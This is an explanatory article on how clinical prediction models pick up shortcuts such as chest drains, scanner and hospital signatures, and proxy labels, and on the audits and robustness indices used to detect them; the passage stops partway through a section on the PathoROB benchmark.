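# How clinical prediction models reproduce regularities in their training data, and what interpretability can show about it

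## What a clinical prediction model learns, and when its prediction is unjustified

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns an estimate, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying within a year. The data can be an image, a heart tracing, a list of past diagnoses or a doctor's notes. Developers train the model on the records of many past patients, along with the answer recorded for each one, and it learns to use whatever in the data helps predict that answer. Often this is a sign of the disease, but it can also be a trace of the hospital, the scanner, the treatment already under way, or the habits of the record-keepers.

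The recorded answer is the label, and any pattern that helps to predict it counts as a regularity, whatever its cause.

### Inputs, outputs and labels

A model for spotting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays takes the brightness values of the pixels as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A common training set, NIH-CXR14, holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Language-processing software extracted its disease labels from radiologists' written reports (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*). A model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict what the software extracted from the radiologist's report on each image.

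*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, which is designed like a language model but uses diagnoses from health records in place of words. It takes a person's diagnosis codes in order, with the age at each, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, and outputs a rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. The label is the next diagnosis in the record and when it occurred. The training data came from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort.

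A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million of them. They start at arbitrary values and are adjusted over many rounds of training. In each round, the model makes predictions for a batch of past patients, and the training program measures how far those predictions are from the labels, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. Training rewards only a lower average error. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that training does not distinguish clues about the patient's state from traces of judgments that clinicians have already made, and that models often settle on whichever regularity is easiest to learn.

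Between input and output, the model turns each input into a list of numbers, its latent representation (also called an embedding, or activations). Delphi-2M uses 120 numbers, which fix a point in a space much as two numbers fix a point on a map, so distances between points are still meaningful. Training tends to bring inputs that call for similar predictions close together. When Shmatko and colleagues plotted where Delphi-2M had placed its diagnosis codes, the codes mostly clustered by chapter of the international disease classification, although the model had never received the chapters. Both types of diabetes were near the eye and nerve damage they cause, and heart attack and septicaemia (blood poisoning) were near death. Some codes, however, were close together because they tended to come from the same source, such as hospital records. Inputs are close in this space when they are similar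 for the purpose of predicting the label, whether or not they are medically related.

Many newer systems reuse representations from a foundation model that other developers pretrained on broad data. The same representations can serve many tasks, and sometimes developers train only a small final layer on top.

### Measuring success

The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because a model can do well on average but poorly in some subgroups, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst.

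Chest drains show why subgroups matter. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to let out the air around a collapsed lung, so patients who have one have already been diagnosed. The patients without drains are mostly the ones who still need the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained on NIH-CXR14, that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a foundation model built from images and reports, on the same dataset, the gap was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, the drain annotations behind that comparison were unreliable, since three of the five images they inspected were labeled "no drain" but showed one.

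Models usually score lower in external validation, which tests them on patients from institutions that did not supply their training data. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version. Outside researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and got 0.63, as Yang and colleagues recount. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before any independent test. An updated version has since scored 0.82 to 0.92.

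### Present, encoded, used, harmful

People often conflate four claims about clinical prediction models, none of which implies the next: that the data contain a correlation, that the model's representation encodes it, that the model uses it to make its prediction, and that this harms patients.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so the two appear together wherever the data are collected. Others come from how people assemble the data. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a Covid detector whose developers took negative X-rays from one collection and positive ones from another. The collections differed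 in how much space the images left above the patient's shoulders, so that space predicted the label. A spurious correlation can exist in a dataset before training, but it becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it. The model then fails where the correlation is absent or reversed.

Under the working definition in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), a model encodes a patient's group if one can decode the group from the model's representation above chance. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from the representation. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 24 patient characteristics, with 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. Across six foundation models, the probes recovered sex with an AUROC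 of 0.942, Black or White race with 0.83, and heart failure with 0.774.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) described it as unclear how to establish whether a prediction uses the information that a representation encodes. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic, retraining the classifier for findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart, and measuring how far its AUROC fell. Removing sex lowered the AUROC by less than 0.001, while removing heart failure, which the representations encoded less well, lowered it by 0.018, the largest drop of all. These results cover only linear use, since a more flexible probe could still recover sex afterwards. But when the researchers removed five of the characteristics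 with a nonlinear method, the ranking was the same.

Harm is even harder to detect by inspecting a model. In the same study, the AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, but removing race lowered it by only 0.0015. Removing race together with the heart conditions that correlate with it did not change the gap, which followed how common each finding was in each group. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Their skin model encoded age strongly and missed acne far more often in older patients, yet training versions with more or less age information did not systematically change the disparity. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, however, models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, so it seems one has to test each case.

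A model can also do harm without relying on a shortcut. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients pointless radiotherapy. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and the hospital treats only patients with a good forecast. The forecasts are sound, because fast-growing tumours do shorten life. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds it from the patients it would help. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates short from long survivors at least as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was a success.

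### Three grounds for calling a prediction unjustified

A prediction is unjustified when the basis for it gives no good reason to believe it about that particular patient. This can happen in three ways.

The cue a model uses may not be evidence of the condition. The space above a patient's shoulders, for example, has no bearing on Covid. A chest drain is strong evidence that a doctor has diagnosed a collapsed lung, but it doesn't help the model identify one in a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet, which is what a hospital would want the model to do.

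The label may measure something other than the condition. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared blood values with recorded diagnoses in 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, which tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% in the anaemia range. The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. With the same inputs, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood tests. One abnormal value does not establish disease, and the anaemia figure needs particular caution because, among anaemia-range participants who still had no record of the condition at a later visit,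 only 26% were still in the range. Testing a model against more recorded diagnoses can also favour a model that reproduces the gaps in those records. Among the anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was low at enrolment.

A better-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used health spending as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed with data from 49,618 patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* attributes the error to the choice of proxy. Spending is easy to measure accurately, so a conventional check of the measurement would have found no problem with it.

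Finally, a model's measured accuracy may come from patients unlike the one it is now used on. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, includes a comparison of two programs that detect lung nodules on CT scans. One found 95.5% of nodules in adults and 53.1% in children. The other found 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children, so the program that did better on adults did worse on children. The children's nodules were about half the size. A program's accuracy on adults gives little reason to trust it on a child, even if nothing is wrong with the cue or the label. However, a commercial X-ray tool for adults performed acceptably on children in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. It did less well at ages 2–6 than at 7–14, perhaps because it can mistake a small child's thymus, a normal gland in the chest, for an enlarged heart.

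Nobody can know how a model will perform on new patients without testing it on them, and such tests are scarce. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation for 173 of 705 studies. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, the share was one third, and the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in external validation. A model that passes one test may still fail later, because populations and care practices change. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on clinical prediction research, concludes that no tool ever counts as fully validated.

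### Right without justification, wrong with it

A prediction can be correct without being justified. Vandenburgh borrows the philosophers' example of someone who looks at a stopped clock and gets the right time by luck, because it happens to be the time at which the clock stopped. The Covid detector can be right in the same way about a patient who has Covid and whose X-ray happens to leave the telltale space. Even a program that uses no image and always answers "no" is right 98% of the time if 2% of patients have a disease.

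When the nodule detector finds a nodule in a child, its prediction is correct but unjustified, because its 95.5% sensitivity was measured in adults. When it misses a nodule in an adult, as it does about once in 22, the doctor who relied on it still had a good reason to do so. Whether a single prediction is correct therefore does not show whether it was justified. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability in the setting of use is enough for justification. Vandenburgh grants that it may be, but argues that trust also requires knowledge, which a model that relies on the wrong features cannot provide.

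A cue can help predict a disease without being a cause or an effect of it. Prognosis has always used stable correlations, whether or not they are causal. In one person's history, a run of digestive diagnoses raised Delphi-2M's estimate of pancreatic cancer risk 19-fold. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading such links as causal, and treating the earlier complaints might do nothing to prevent the cancer. Causation hardly matters for deciding whom to examine, as long as the link also holds among the people being assessed. Many of the model's links seem to hold elsewhere. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.67 on Danish records, compared with 0.69 on later UK Biobank data.

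Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned probably should not be applied outside its training data. The model predicts a rate of septicaemia eight times higher for people who have any other hospital data. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and some UK Biobank participants' hospital records were missing, so part of the difference reflects whose records were included. Another part may be real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the eightfold figure alone does not show how much each explanation contributes.

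## How training turns a regularity in the data into a rule in the model

Delphi-2M linked hospital records with septicaemia because the link lowered its average error on the training data. Training minimises this error, so a model can learn any cue that lowers it, whether or not the cue has medical meaning.

### The average loss

For each patient in the training data, a loss function turns the distance between the model's output and the label into a penalty. The average error that training lowers is the mean of these penalties:

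average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of patients, x₁ is the data about the first patient, y₁ is that patient's label, f is the model and ℓ is the loss function. For yes-or-no labels, developers usually choose cross-entropy. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

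The formula has no term for why a cue goes with the label. Training weights a chest drain and a visibly collapsed lung only by how much each helps predict the recorded label. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, developers supply images and labels but no account of what defines each class, so the task as posed does not rule out a shortcut.

### A thousand chest X-rays

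Suppose 500 of 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital show a pneumothorax. Doctors have already put a chest drain into 400 of those patients, and 25 of the other 500 have a drain for another reason.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The rule "drain means pneumothorax" correctly classifies 875 of these 1,000 images (87.5%). It detects 400 of the 500 collapsed lungs (80% sensitivity) and misses the 100 that nobody has treated yet.

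A radiologist would look for the edge of the collapsed lung, a thin, often faint line. Suppose the model can use this cue to classify 70% of images correctly, whether or not the patient has the disease or a drain. A rule based on the lung edge then finds 70 of the 100 untreated patients, but it classifies only 700 images correctly overall. The drain rule scores better because the average loss counts every image equally.

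Real models output probabilities. The best estimate from the drain alone is 94% for a patient with a drain (400 of 425) and 17% for a patient without one (100 of 575). A model that outputs these estimates has an average loss of 0.36. A model that uses only the lung edge outputs 70% or 30% and has a loss of 0.61. A model that outputs 50% for every image has a loss of 0.69. Learning the drain therefore reduces the loss by 0.33, four times as much as learning the lung edge.

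A real model would probably use both cues. If the cues are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, adding the lung edge to the drain lowers the loss from 0.361 to 0.325, less than half the reduction the lung edge would give by itself. The model then gives an untreated patient with a visible lung edge a risk of 33%. If the hospital acts on risks above 50%, the model still misses all 100 untreated patients. With a threshold of 30%, it would find 70 of them but raise roughly 140 more false alarms.

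### Why a test at the same hospital hides the fault

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test the finished model on it. In this hospital, drains and collapsed lungs would appear together in a random sample of new images about as often as before. The drain rule would again be right about 87.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.875, and the test would look like a success.

If the model is then used on 1,000 emergency department patients, half of whom have a pneumothorax and none of whom have been treated, the drain rule predicts no pneumothorax for every patient. It is correct for half of them but misses every collapsed lung, while the lung-edge rule is still correct for 70% of patients. The estimated 17% probability of pneumothorax in a patient without a drain was correct in the training data, but the true figure here is 50%.

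*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this kind "shortcut learning" and illustrates them with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also give the right answers on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

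The same problem affects the choice between models. Developers often train several versions and keep the one that does best on another held-out dataset, the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that this set often contains the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a version that relies on them scores well in selection as well as testing. The validation set may also include too few patients without the cue for developers to compare versions reliably on them.

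### Easy cues

In the example, the model came to rely on the drain only because it was the more accurate cue. Real training also favours cues that are easy to extract from the input. A drain is a distinct object with a sharp outline, whereas recognising a faint lung edge among ribs and blood vessels takes more elaborate computation.

How easy a cue is to learn depends on how the developers built and trained the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location as a shortcut in their toy problem. They also cite evidence that the usual training procedure, which improves the parameters in many small steps, tends to arrive at simple functions, and that large steps favour simple patterns shared across many examples. Cross-entropy also favours simple cues, because once a network has found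 one that predicts well, there is little loss left to drive further learning. In the example of the thousand X-rays, once the network has learned to use the drain, learning to use the lung edge can reduce the loss by much less.

In a study of medical images, *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) found that the visual complexity of a shortcut correlated with how deep in the network it appeared and with how far the model relied on it. Ease of learning does not explain every shortcut, however. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models sometimes adopt a spurious cue that is no easier to learn than the relevant one, and are more likely to do so when the relevant one is noisier. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. In the example, such a model would store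 the 100 untreated patients one by one without ever learning to recognise a lung edge.

### Several rules, one score

So far the drain has been the better predictor. Suppose the images were sharper and the lung edge was as informative as the drain. Two models could then reach the same average loss, one using the drain and the other using the lung edge, and the training objective would not favor either.

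D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the standard treatment of this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the parameters' random starting values.

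They separate this from cases in which the most accurate model has to use the spurious cue. One of their examples is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so no model could reach the lowest possible loss without using the ink. The original thousand X-rays are another such case. But D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way often go wrong in different ways, which a conflict between accuracy and avoiding the spurious cue cannot explain by itself.

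Researchers took a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and repeated the last stage of its training ten times, changing only the random starting values. They then tested all ten versions on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but the difference in spread was larger than sample size would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

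A similar experiment with a skin-condition model gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between versions of the model more than expected by chance in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the result exploratory.

Researchers trained a model to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen versions scored almost the same on ordinary test data, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure suited to rare outcomes. The researchers then shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. Both changes affected some medical information, since kidney function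 varies over the day and the removed tests are partly informative. But the predictions of a model that relied only on the state of the kidneys should have changed little, and some versions' predictions changed much less than others'.

Underspecification also means that developers can sometimes avoid a shortcut without losing accuracy, by choosing a model that scores equally well but doesn't rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day, and it did as well as before on the ordinary test. But with the original thousand X-rays, a model that ignored the drain would score worse at the hospital that supplied the data.

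### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

The numbers in the worked example are close to those of a real dataset. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on NIH-CXR14, the chest X-ray collection described earlier. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked every image in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

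The model's overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in those without. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in patients with a drain and 60% of the time in patients without one. The overall figure came mostly from patients with a drain, who needed the model least because they were already being treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

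Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and the average hides poor performance on some of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. Their hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. A model trained to separate normal from abnormal limb X-rays had an AUROC of 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels in that dataset marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model had learned partly from incorrect labels.

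This means the gap between patients with and without drains fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it. An AUROC of 0.77 on untreated patients is far better than a rule based only on drains could achieve, so the model must have learned other signs as well. Patients with drains might also have larger collapses, which any model would find more easily.

A later experiment, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), changed the data instead of only splitting the results. Models were known to differ in how well they detect pneumothorax in men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two sexes. With the natural distribution of drains, the difference in detection was significant (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the data by drain, they no longer found a significant difference (p > 0.1). This is better evidence that models use the drain, although a non-significant result does not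 show that there is no difference. A later section covers subsequent attempts to correct the drain shortcut inside a model using sparse autoencoder features.

Finding such subgroups by hand takes work, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which grouped the test images by their latent representations and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. The method worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For the limb X-rays, the groups barely differed in how often they contained implants or joint disease, although the model's performance on these two subgroups differed widely.

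*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models that process images and text together, with failures concentrated on particular findings. Its main result also held on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss abnormalities that appear as a distortion of the breast's normal structure, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

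### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

A chest drain is related to a collapsed lung, but Hill, Koback and Schilling chose labels with no plausible connection to the image. They trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of joint disease, to predict whether the patient abstained from beer or from refried beans. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, calls the accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language people use about AI, calls it moderate. That seems the better word, since the result is interesting because the accuracy is above chance at all.

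The models drew on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers that identified the clinical site. They could also learn to predict the year an image was taken. Eating and drinking habits probably varied between the places and groups of people in the study, so anything in an image that identified the place also gave a little information about diet. Some of the signal could also have come from the patients' bodies, since a knee X-ray carries information about sex and age, though Hill says the problem goes beyond such clues.

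Removing the cues one at a time helped little. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a model prevented from learning one such element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". ZME Science likewise reported that the patterns persisted after extensive preprocessing of the images. The loss argument predicts this. Learning weaker cues reduces the loss little while a strong one is available, but reduces it more once the strong one is removed.

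The study matters most for research that uses models to discover new signs of disease. If a model predicts a condition from an image that nobody thought could show it, the image may contain an unknown sign, or the model may have recognized the clinic where it was taken. Accuracy on held-out images from the same study can't distinguish these explanations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking how well a deliberately crude method does on the same task. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* shows how much this check can reveal. It pooled retinal photographs from several collections, and all the images of diabetic eye disease came from one that stored its files 1,024 pixels wide, while the others used 512. The rule "1,024 pixels means diabetic retinopathy" uses only the image width, and it was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

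### Auditing the data before training

The file-width rule was easy to test once somebody thought of it. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, runs this kind of check on every attribute that a dataset records. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July 2026. Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, told The Jerusalem Post why they built it: "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

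G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability measures how well a model could infer the attribute from the input. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it has some of both. For example, a patient's postcode might predict a disease, but an image model can't use the postcode if nothing in the image is related to it.

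Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the attribute is known, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after. For the thousand X-rays, with the drain as the attribute, these are 0.69 and 0.36, the same as the average losses without and with the drain. Raw utility is therefore how much a cue can lower the average loss, which is 0.33 for the drain and 0.08 for the lung edge. Drenkow and colleagues adjust it for chance and for the number of categories, so a score of 1 means the attribute fully determines the label.

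To measure detectability, they train a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, test it on cases held out of its training, and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An image may reveal the attribute only by revealing the disease. For example, a model could predict that a patient has a drain by detecting the collapsed lung. Where the disease shapes the image, they therefore train one attribute model on the cases with the disease and another on the cases without it. They skip this split where the input determines the label, because splitting could then create an association that does not otherwise exist.

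They applied the method to three datasets. For 25,331 skin photographs with labels for malignancy, the scores were as follows.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

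The top three attributes describe how the picture was taken and stored, and they are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Models could recover an image's original height and width even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect, but a model would have gained nothing by using it as a shortcut because it was unrelated to the label in this dataset.

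The second dataset held 5,201 excerpts from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Performance could still differ by race or sex, because specialty can stand in for both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. The third dataset held 34,386 intensive care records, labelled for death, and contained easily detectable attributes such as a missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator.

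To show what utilities of about 0.05 could mean in practice, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial mark into the data, made it as easy to detect as possible, and varied how strongly it was associated with the label. They trained models on these data and tested them on cases where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utility of the strongest attributes in the skin data, the AUROC fell by about 0.2, and some attributes in the intensive care data implied a similar drop. These are worst cases, because a camera would seldom switch from predicting cancer to predicting its absence in every patient, and real attributes are harder to detect than the artificial mark.

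A high score is also only a reason to investigate further. Ventilator use is both a treatment decision and a sign of how ill someone is. G-AUDIT cannot determine which role it should play in a prediction of death, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know the field. The audit does not show whether a particular model uses the attribute, because it examines the data before any such model exists.

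G-AUDIT's most serious limit is that it can score only what somebody has recorded. Its developers suggest that it would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but it would have needed a column for drains, which in NIH-CXR14 a radiologist had to create by hand after noticing the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same objection to all checks that rely on recorded attributes, because they miss failures that come from properties of the image signal itself. Grouping images by their latent representations, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, needs no such records. According to the same paper, it can miss failures too, because training pushes networks to discard variation that does not help the prediction, and the representation may not preserve a subtle difference in how a scanner formed the image.

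## Hospital, scanner and staining signatures in medical images

Differences in how scanners form images are often too small for a doctor to notice, yet a model can use them to identify the hospital. This distorts diagnosis when hospitals treat different mixes of patients.

### How a place marks an image

Several steps in producing a chest X-ray leave marks on the image. The detector has a characteristic resolution and noise pattern. Staff choose the exposure, position the patient and place a small metal L or R in the beam to label the side, and the style of these letters varies between hospitals. The manufacturer's software adjusts the contrast, and the archive may crop the image, compress it or print text in a corner.

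Tissue slides go through even more handling. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The shade depends on the reagents, the staining time and the thickness of the section. The digital image also depends on the slide scanner's optics, resolution, compression and image processing.

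These signatures help a model predict disease only when the share of sick patients differs between sources. A cancer centre sees more tumours than a district hospital, hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and researchers often take positive and negative cases from different collections. Identifying the source then lowers the average loss, so the model learns to use these signatures like any other predictive cue.

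### Pneumonia, hip fractures and Covid-19

The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. A network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.861, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. A pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

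In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley and colleagues trained a model that detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They also built a test set in which details about the patient and the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner model, did not help predict fractures. On this set the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The hip-fracture model described earlier shows that X-rays reveal fractures, but this model had learned little about what fractures look like.

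In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied COVID-19 detectors whose positive and negative images came from separate collections. The detectors' AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but fell steeply on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the metal letters used to mark the patient's left or right side.

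### Nearest neighbours in pathology foundation models

Unlike those networks, which each served a single diagnosis, a pathology foundation model supplies representations for many, so every classifier built on it can use a hospital signature in those representations. Developers pretrain these models without disease labels on patches, which are small squares cut from scanned slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining favours representations that capture whatever recurs in the images, including stain and scanner effects as well as tissue structures.

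In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data, to test whether biology or the hospital has more influence on these representations. TCGA is risky for training because each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code alone reveals the cancer. De Jong and colleagues therefore chose five cancers and five centres that overlapped, with at least three centres for each cancer and at least three cancers from each centre.

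For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in the latent space and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Summed over all patches, these counts give the Robustness Index:

Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

A score above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre does on which patches lie close together. A representation that separated the cancers perfectly and ignored the centre would score about 4 on these data, since roughly a quarter of each patch's same-cancer neighbours would come from the same centre by chance.

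Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten models to score above 1. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93. Newer models were not always more robust, as Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 while the older Phikon scored 0.84. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representation identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

De Jong and colleagues also traced the classification errors to particular images. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could identify the neighbours that misled it. They did this for breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher in every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest misleading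 neighbours. When the classifier mistook colon cancer for breast cancer, the misleading breast patches nearly always came from the same centre as the colon patch.

### PathoROB and its scale

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, released in 2025 and published in a journal in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. The robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to Ebbert and Della Corte's *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

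These scores can't be compared directly with Virchow2's 1.2, because PathoROB uses a different formula. In the original index, a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of the ratio, although it gives no clue as to which similarity brought it close. PathoROB counts only neighbours that share one of the two:

PathoROB index = same class, other centre / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

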